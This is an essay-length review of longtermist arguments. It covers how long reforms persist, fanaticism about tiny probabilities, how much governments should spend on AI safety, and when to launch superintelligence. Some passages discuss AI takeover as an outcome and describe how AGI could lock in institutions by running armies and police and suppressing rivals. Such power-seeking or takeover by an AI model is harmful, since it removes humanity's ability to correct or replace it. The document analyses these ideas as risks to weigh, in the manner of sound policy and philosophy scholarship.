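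He therefore concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds if people should simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends entirely on tiny chances of enormous benefits. He also sees some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, for example, nearly all the value arrives within a million years.

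### Why most reforms fade

The same model applies to laws and values. A reform makes a lasting difference only if it stays in place and would not have happened later anyway. Suppose a country makes AI companies hire outside auditors. Each year there is a 2% chance that a later government repeals the law, and a 3% chance that a later government would have passed it if it didn't already exist. The law therefore has about a 5% chance each year of ceasing to make a difference. The difference lasts 20 years on average and has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century.

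Extinction is permanent, whereas a country without an audit law can still pass one next year. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that most ways of improving the far future, other than preventing existential catastrophes, depend on long and speculative causal chains. They think the usual argument for longtermism supports spending more on a few technological risks, but doesn't show that we should base nearly every choice on its effects on the far future.

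Even preventing extinction has a vast effect only if the risk of extinction later becomes very low, as the time of perils hypothesis assumes. A commenter on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) argues that if settling space makes people safe, it might protect their ideas and social structures in the same way.

Extinction may also matter less to the long-run future if another civilisation would replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. If the replacements would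 be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody would replace us.

This reduction makes sense for a future in which civilisation fills much of space for billions of years, but it is too large for shorter futures. If another species needed 100 million years to build a civilisation, our extinction would leave Earth without one until then. If humanity would have lasted only a million years, a new species could have appeared after us anyway, so its arrival would hardly make up for the loss.

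MacAskill also challenges people who think we can predict the long-term effects of extinction but not of anything else. AI systems would probably carry on after a takeover, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long term is already comparing two civilisations, one run by AI and one run by humans. He sees no strong reason to make that comparison but refuse to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

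Comparing an AI takeover with continued human control and comparing two governments both require a judgement about the quality of distant futures. The first comparison may be easier, because AI systems might have no experiences at all, whereas people living under either government would. Someone can therefore be confident that an AI takeover would be bad without being as confident about every political choice.

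### Could AI make institutions last for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the main reasons institutions have faded in the past, and let people build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. "Lock-in" means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, such as extinction or a permanent world dictatorship.

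Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave many questions open, and the people who wrote them die. An institution could instead store a complete AI mind that understands its goals in detail and can judge new cases. The institution would keep copies of this mind in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each copy of a digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million.

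The institution would also have to keep acting on those goals. AI systems loyal to it would run the government, the army and the police. Systems that keep learning might slowly change their aims, so the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original mind for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than leaving it to the Supreme Court. The institution could also reset other systems regularly, or have many of them vote.

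Finally, the institution would need to survive attacks and disasters. If it dominated the world, its AI systems could watch for rebellions and stop rivals from building powerful weapons. Energy sources that don't need sunlight would help it survive an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and it could leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

The argument assumes that researchers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, and that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution. It shows at most that lock-in is possible, not that anyone will attempt it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't rule out every source of change in AI systems' aims, so they are least sure that those aims would stay the same. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for a few million years, since it could stop all economic and technological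 progress.

If they are right, events could cancel reforms far less often. If the chance of cancellation fell to one in a million per year, a reform that would normally last 20 years on average would last a million. That would make it 50,000 times as valuable, if each year counts equally.

MacAskill describes other ways this could happen. Rulers might stop ageing, or design their successors to share their values. People might alter their own minds so that they could never change their beliefs. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to settle them might keep them forever. Hutchinson doubts that the first settlers would have such an advantage, because later spacecraft might be faster and overtake them.

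MacAskill also argues that rulers could secure permanent power in stages. They could secure ten years of power, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. However, reaching a million years would take 17 stages, and if each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be only 17%. Lasting much longer would require the chance of failure to keep shrinking with each stage.

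History gives mixed evidence about how much immortality would help rulers keep power. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that leaders' deaths were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. AI would therefore have to protect rulers from coups, wars and rebellions as well as old age.

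Hutchinson notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that advanced AI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly. She isn't sure how much weight to give this, because the world after advanced AI may be too different for history to be a good guide. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the upheavals would stop once people had invented all the major technologies, or earlier if one group was already dominant.

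In a reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill gives a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He gives a less than 1% chance of an event that permanently stops life from Earth spreading to the stars. He accepts that the first figure would be lower if it included only events whose effects we can predict, but thinks it would still be much higher than the second.

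Predictability seems the weakest part of the case for trying to influence values and institutions. MacAskill suggests that the US founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if their liberal values survive long enough for AI to enforce them. But the founders couldn't have known that a machine might one day do this. Politicians in 2026 know about AI and can be fairly sure that a permanent dictatorship would be bad, but they have much less reason to be sure whether a particular audit law or export ban makes such a dictatorship more likely.

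### Side effects that nobody can foresee

A measure that lowers extinction risk will also change which companies succeed, which countries lead and who is born. Some of these side effects might last as long as the intended effect. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for our inability to tell whether an action will do more good than harm once we include all its remote effects. Tarsney quotes an early version of this worry from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no rational person would rely on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead.

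We can ignore some remote effects because we have no reason to expect good ones more than bad ones. Starting a meeting five minutes late might cause or prevent the birth of a tyrant, and the two possibilities cancel out in expected value. Remote effects are harder to ignore when we have reasons to expect both good and bad ones but don't know how strong those reasons are. For example, strict AI regulation might prevent extinction but leave a few companies or governments with too much power.

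Suppose a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a free future would be good. If the measure in the standard example raises the chance of a free future by one percentage point by lowering extinction risk, but also shifts half a percentage point of probability from a free future to permanent tyranny, its long-run benefit disappears. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny that precisely. The measure may also have important effects that nobody has thought of yet.

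Tarsney's model assumes people can give each possibility a precise probability. Some philosophers think we should use ranges instead when the evidence is this weak. If the added chance of tyranny could be anywhere from zero to one percentage point, the measure looks good at the low end of that range and bad at the high end, and we can't decide whether to adopt it by expected value alone.

*Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* (Tristan D, 2024) summarises a related objection by the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek. They argue that we can't predict how our actions will affect the far future or what people will value then. Contraceptives, for instance, helped change views about sex. Ord replies in the discussion that some things are useful whatever people value, such as being alive, having a working civilisation and a healthy environment, and keeping their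 options open. Another commenter objects that helping the far future is like helping a country we have never seen and can't contact.

Ord answers the worry about values well, since people need to be alive to pursue almost any goal. His answer to the worry about effects is weaker. He accepts that it isn't always easy to know whether an action will secure basic goods such as survival, and an attempt to secure survival can do more harm than good even if survival itself is good for nearly everyone. His reply works best for measures with limited side effects, such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour before release, and less well for measures that give someone lasting power.

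### May one generation bind later ones?

Even if we could shape the distant future reliably, we might not be entitled to. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to bind them. He used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate how long one generation's decisions should last. Half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be gone by then, so he concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years, and that a generation should not take on public debts it couldn't repay within that time.

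Madison replied in 1790 that earlier generations also leave improvements behind, and that people who benefit can fairly inherit some of the cost. For example, later generations benefit from a debt that pays for defence against an invasion. He also feared that laws with fixed end dates would make government unstable.

A constitution that AI enforces for a million years is an extreme case of what Jefferson opposed. But his calculation of a 19-year limit relies on people dying. If the people who adopted the constitution never died, the limit would never apply, even though everyone born later would live under rules they had no part in choosing.

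Preventing extinction seems to avoid Jefferson's objection, because it leaves later generations with choices instead of binding them. They can change the institutions they inherit. One commenter in Tristan D's discussion adds that they can also let humanity die out if they don't want it to continue, whereas extinction now would leave nobody to choose. This reply is strong as long as later people are free to decide. People living under a permanent dictatorship, or digital minds controlled by someone else, might not be.

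The reply also supports the aim of survival, but not every way of achieving it. For example, a treaty that had AI systems monitor every laboratory forever would restrict later generations as much as any constitution.

Letting such rules expire unless people renew them would give later generations more freedom but less safety. Suppose a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone needs renewal every 19 years, and each renewal has a 1% chance of failing. The ban would then have about a 41% chance of lapsing at least once in a thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise in which institutions resist every change except those from sources people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution could protect the ban from a coup while still letting voters repeal it.

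## Should a small chance of an enormous future decide the estimate?

Suppose someone is almost certain that if humanity survives this century, 10¹⁶ more people will live. They also assign a one-in-a-million chance to a future with 10³⁴ people, a tenth of Bostrom's figure for the human lives that known physics allows. The larger future adds 10²⁸ expected lives, a trillion times the 10¹⁶ they think likely. This raises the value of the measure in the standard example from 10¹⁴ expected lives to 10²⁶.

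A scenario this person thinks will almost certainly not happen therefore determines their time horizon, and would do so unless they put its chance below about one in 10¹⁸. An even less likely scenario could displace it, because a one-in-10²⁰ chance of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives would add ten billion times as many expected lives.

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* objects that preventing extinction may hardly change the chance of an enormous future, and may mostly make slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. The post compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be somewhere else in the house than on Mars.

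But futures with similar value can have different causes. A vaccine that saves a baby from measles usually gives the child roughly the same prospects as other children, rather than just one more week of life. The post is right that the link needs evidence, since a world that narrowly avoided an AI catastrophe might remain unusually dangerous. But even if such a world had only a thousandth of the usual chance of reaching 10³⁴ lives, the measure would be worth 10²³ lives.

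### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous benefits decide what is best. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of some larger benefit is better. He imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future, and has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. A donor who maximises expected value will fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people.

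This seems absurd to many people, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of reasonable choices can lead to it. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current level. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

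Anyone who thinks the original ticket was better must reject one of the trades or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rejecting a trade requires believing that no increase in the prize is large enough to make up for a tiny fall in its probability.

Beckstead and Thomas give a second example to show how hard that is to defend. A machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it to save 10,000, except in 1% of the cases where it works, when it saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the same 1% of cases. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepts every improvement has agreed that a large enough prize can make up for a small loss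 of probability.

Accepting fanaticism has troubling implications too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any certain finite benefit. A stranger could also get a fanatic's money just by promising a large enough reward, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. These mistakes mostly involve neglecting probabilities that matter, so they give us little reason to trust a gamble at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where no evidence could show whether the true chance was a trillion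 times smaller.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The measure is worth 10¹⁴ lives under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, which exclude the one-in-a-million future, and 10²⁶ lives under Monton's, which includes it.

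The result can also jump. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the measure's value would rise from 10¹⁴ lives to 10²⁸ if the chance of the larger future went from just below the threshold to just above it.

The simple rule also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If a 5% risk of extinction from AI is spread evenly over a century, the chance on any particular day is about 1 in 730,000. Someone who treated each day as a separate outcome could use Buffon's threshold to ignore the entire risk.

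Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing extinction into days no longer matters, because extinctions on different days stay next to each other in the ranking. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. According to a summary of her paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she thinks extinction is unlikely to fall at either end of the ranking, since better and worse futures both have a reasonable chance.

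Tail discounting can still lead someone to ignore a risk of extinction. Suppose extinction were the worst possible outcome and had a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening. Someone who ignored the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000, would spend nothing to prevent it.

### Bounded value and risk aversion

We could instead hold that extra lives add less and less value as their number grows, so that the total never exceeds some bound B. For instance, N future lives might count as N × B/(N + B). With a bound of 10¹⁸, a future of 10¹⁶ lives counts almost in full, while 10³⁴ lives count as just under 10¹⁸. The one-in-a-million chance then contributes about a ten-thousandth of the measure's value.

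Beckstead and Thomas object that a bound makes our choices depend on distant events we can't influence. Suppose astronomers discovered that 10²⁰ happy lives had already been lived in other galaxies. Under the same formula, the total would already be close to the bound, and another 10¹⁶ lives would count as only about 10¹². Those past lives would make preventing human extinction roughly 10,000 times less important. A lower bound on bad outcomes is even harder to accept, because once a future contained enough suffering, more of it would hardly matter.

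Ordinary caution about risk doesn't remove the problem. In standard expected utility theory, risk aversion means that each extra life adds less utility than the last, which prevents fanaticism only if utility has an upper bound. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative that adjusts the probabilities instead. If a gamble offers a benefit with probability p and otherwise nothing, the benefit gets a weight of r(p), which is lower than p for a cautious person. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion. At that weight, 10³⁴ lives still count as 10²², a million times the 10¹⁶ in the likely future.

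The table gives the measure's value under each rule, assuming that survival almost certainly leads to 10¹⁶ lives and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 10³⁴.

| Rule | Value of the measure, in lives |
|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | 10²⁶ |
| Ignore outcomes below 1 in 10,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Ignore outcomes below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 10²⁶ |
| Bound of 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Bound of 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
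| Bound of 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| Risk aversion with r(p) = p² | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Risk aversion can also change whether reducing extinction risk looks good at all. Buchak's theory starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose that r squares this chance and that survival would certainly lead to 10¹⁶ good lives. A measure that raises the chance of survival from 95% to 96% then raises the weight on those lives from 0.9025 to 0.9216. This makes the measure worth 1.9 × 10¹⁴ lives, nearly twice its value to someone who is neutral about risk.

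Now suppose survival has a 10% chance of leading to 10¹⁶ good lives, a 5% chance of leading to 10¹⁶ lives that are as bad as the others are good, and otherwise leads to little of value. A risk-neutral person still gains the equivalent of 5 trillion good lives from the measure. The cautious person loses the equivalent of about 7.6 trillion, because extinction would now avoid the worst outcome. The effect of risk aversion on the case for preventing extinction therefore depends on how likely terrible futures are.

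Being unsure which rule is right can lead back to fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in a bound of 10¹⁸ and puts the remaining 0.1% on expected value with no bound. If they can average the results, the measure is worth about 10²³ lives, nearly all of it from the theory they reject. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty this way must be fanatical if they give fanaticism any credence. Following only the most plausible theory avoids this, but it could mean ignoring a rival with a 49% chance of being right.

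### Futures too distant to calculate

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we can't justifiably expect anything we do now to have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. He therefore rejects calculations that reach that far ahead, whatever rule we use for small probabilities.

The Latecomer compares giving $100,000 for malaria drugs with using the money as fuel to burn down a neighbour's house. If the universe lasts forever, either act could start an endless chain of good and bad effects. Even a 0.001% chance of this puts ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, into both expected values, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the donation.

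Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, reply that we should add up the differences between two options instead of comparing their totals. Suppose three people have well-being of 0, 1 and 1 in one world and 1, 0 and 0 in another, while infinitely many other people have well-being of 1 in both. Both totals are infinite, but the first world is worse by 1 for one person, better by 1 for two people and the same for everyone else, so it is better by 1 overall.

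One approach to uncertain outcomes is to compare how likely each level of well-being is at each place or for each person. Nobody has reason to think that giving to charity makes a happy life after the heat death of the universe more likely than arson does. Those remote effects therefore don't affect the comparison, even though the two acts would in fact lead to different lives.

This reply works for malaria drugs but less well for extinction. If humanity survives, its descendants might create new universes or run infinite computations, so a measure that reduces extinction risk predictably raises the chance of infinitely many lives. If all those lives would be good, the measure is infinitely better than doing nothing, and fanaticism returns in an extreme form. If infinitely many would be good and infinitely many bad, the two options may be impossible to compare. Tarsney and Wilkinson think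 their approach has good prospects but accept that these cases are unresolved.

Schwitzgebel also argues that finite calculations can support almost anything. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but makes the survivors more careful, lowering extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. He uses the example to argue that plausible stories about the distant future can lead to opposite conclusions, not to recommend war.

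If we can't tell whether a nuclear war would make the distant future better or worse, those effects cancel and we judge the war by the people it kills. The same reasoning could remove the distant benefits of preventing extinction, but those benefits are less speculative. Humans can't live in the distant future unless humanity survives, whereas a war would help that future only if its survivors stayed more careful for thousands of years. This doesn't show that future human lives would be good, or that humanity's survival would be better for other species.

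His remaining argument is that small chances of failure build up over time. He supposes that the good effects of an action have only a 10% chance of lasting through each million years, which gives them a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting a billion years. But a 10% chance per million years is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 4,300 per century, so the effects would still last about 4,300 centuries on average. At today's population, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth about 360 billion lives.

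The figure of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ also depends on our being certain of the 10% risk. Even a small chance that the risk is much lower would raise the figure enormously. Schwitzgebel still thinks we should worry about existential risk, based on "humble and imperfect guesses" about the next few hundred years.

### Which probability is tiny?

A 5% chance of extinction from AI is far above all three thresholds, and so is the one-percentage-point reduction for a government that can adopt the measure by itself. In expectation, the measure would save 82 million people alive today. That benefit doesn't depend on an unlikely future, so someone who rejects fanaticism completely can still have a strong reason to adopt the measure.

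A single donor's chance of making the difference is far smaller. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that the money removes 1% of that risk. If the effect is proportional to spending, $10,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which saves about 0.8 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

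Giving the same $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about 2.5 lives, so the case for AI safety depends on future people, though not very many of them. Kosonen calculates that giving to AI safety saves more lives if humanity lasts 265 years with a population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years. That comes to about 36 billion lives, slightly more than the 20 to 30 billion future births in the low-fertility projection.

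The donor might still object that a 1-in-10-billion chance of making a difference is too small to count. Kosonen answers with a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have 100,000 cheap defences, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping it. Launching them all has a better than 99% chance of success, but anyone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 won't launch any. She suggests that people should consider the chance that everyone's efforts together will make a difference.

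A reader of the summary objects that people who judge acts by their consequences should compare only the options available to them, and a donor can't choose what everyone else does. This is a good objection to using the group's probability, but the asteroid case also supports a simpler answer. We can apply the threshold to the probability of an outcome rather than to the difference one person makes to it. In the standard example, extinction from AI has a 5% chance, so it counts, and so does any reduction in that chance, even 1 in 10 billion. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a future of 10³⁴ lives with a one-in-a-million chance doesn't count. The donor can therefore ignore the enormous future and still count their own small effect on the risk of extinction.

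## How does the horizon change decisions about AI?

Governments worried about AI have to decide how much to spend on safety and whether to slow development. People who count only present lives and people who count the far future can agree on much of the spending. They disagree far more about slowing development, because people alive today are growing old while they wait for safer AI, but humanity as a whole has time to wait.

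### What safety is worth to people alive today

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) points out that at this rate a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. He compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

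In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and δ is the extinction risk. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so if that value is $10 million, V is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

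The full model lets η change as spending rises, and uses these inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
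| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the central values, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, even if they don't care about anyone born later. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and the spending achieved little. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

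Jones's recommendations seem too high for his own inputs. In the central case, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each of them $85,000. Yet he recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which is more than one and a half years' GDP. The units appear to be mismatched. Jones measures the value of life in years of income but compares it with spending measured in ten-year blocks of income, so the benefit looks ten times larger than it is.

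If we correct the units, the best amount to spend is zero in every individual case that Jones works through for present people alone. Adding one future generation to the central case raises it to about 2.7% of GDP a year. If the risk is 5%, as in the standard example, present people should spend about 8.3% of GDP a year for their own sake. The claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios therefore holds only if the risk is higher, the horizon is longer or the spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

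It is pessimistic to assume that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. Spending could easily be more effective than that, at least at first. Kosonen's cautious estimate was that $1 billion lowers extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. If she is roughly right, the first few billion dollars are easily worth spending, even for people who give no weight to future generations.

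### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case that also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

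At $10 million per life, a programme that lowered this risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. More than half of the risk comes from AI, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative. They also treat every existential catastrophe from AI as killing billions, although a permanent AI takeover might leave most people alive. Even if their AI estimate were halved, the average American would still face a risk of about 0.7%.

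Shulman and Thornley prefer an argument based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a longtermist one for political reasons. A government that gave full weight to trillions of future lives would have to impose extreme costs on voters for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis as a standard tool, and Shulman and Thornley think applying it to catastrophes would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy.

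US government analysis also discounts later benefits. In 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on assessing regulations, to set a standard discount rate of 2% a year. The 2003 version had used 3% and 7%, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate it. The choice of rate makes a modest difference to the value of preventing a catastrophe ten years away. A life saved then keeps 82% of its value at 2%, 74% at 3% and 51% at 7%. A life saved a century from now keeps 14%, 5% and 0.1%, so a government that used 7% would give very little weight to the deaths of everyone alive in 2126.

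Longtermists can object that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still fund too little. Suppose a $10 billion refuge could shelter 100,000 people and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing human extinction by saving them. It would save ten present lives in expectation, worth $100 million, so a government that counts only present people should not build it. If survival leads to 10¹⁴ future lives, the refuge is worth 10 billion lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley accept that some projects, especially refuges, do little for present people. They want governments to fund these projects only as far as present people are willing to pay for the sake of later generations.

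Governments also tend to count only their own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a national analysis leaves out about 96% of the present lives that a safety measure would protect. The claim that ordinary analysis achieves almost as much as longtermism is plausible for cheap measures that protect everyone, such as testing AI systems before release, but less so for refuges or for a long slowdown that would require large sacrifices from people alive today.

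### How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who counts every future life should accept a delay of more than ten million years in exchange for cutting existential risk by one percentage point. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. By the same reasoning, the same cut in risk is worth a delay of 10,000 years if the future would last a million years, and ten years if it would last a thousand.

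This calculation leaves out the risk of extinction from other dangers during the wait. At 0.1% a year, that risk would cancel the gain in about ten years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks the same question for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it is safe, would find a way to stop ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

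(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is so high because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it added none, launching would shorten life expectancy at any level of risk. Discounting also lowers the limit, since most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The limit is 54% at a discount rate of 2% a year, 44% at 3% and 26% at 7%.

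The 97% limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If research can make AI safer, people may do better to wait, but some of them will die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk of catastrophe is p today and research reduces it at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's best delay is

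t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula without any discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
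| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch.

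On these assumptions, cutting the risk from 5% to 4%, as in the standard example, is worth a delay of about five months to people alive today. For someone who counts every future life, the delay implied by Bostrom's 2003 figure is more than 20 million times longer. His two positions are consistent, since he noted in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives have more reason to want fast progress.

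### Why build quickly and then pause?

Bostrom also considers when a delay would do the most good. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once superintelligence exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. He expects this work to reduce the risk quickly at first, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

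Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists. Research reduces it at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, 25% a year for the next twelve and 5% a year after that. The risk falls to about 13% after four months and 10% after sixteen. About 3% of people die during the pause, but the chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 90%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and 2.5% of people would die in that time, so people now alive should want to launch at sixteen months.

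If research before the system exists also reduces the risk by only 5% a year, waiting at that stage is not worthwhile either. Bostrom therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before wide deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

Other assumptions change the length of the wait but not this pattern. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer. Discounting also favours a longer wait if life after launch would be longer but no better than now. If it would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom also finds that developers do better to decide when to launch in response to safety tests than to fix a date in advance, since they can launch sooner if a system keeps passing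 and later if it keeps failing.

He warns that a real pause could also go wrong, because a ban might push research into secret or military programmes, require oppressive enforcement or become permanent. He finds it safer for the leading company to use up some of its lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any such lead is now only a few months, which may be too short for the sixteen-month pause in the example above. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

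### Objections to the case for speed

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and suspects that stating this restriction lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while still encouraging an AI race. He also thinks Bostrom puts too much weight on well-being and too little on what people want. He expects that most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a small chance that AI kills everyone.

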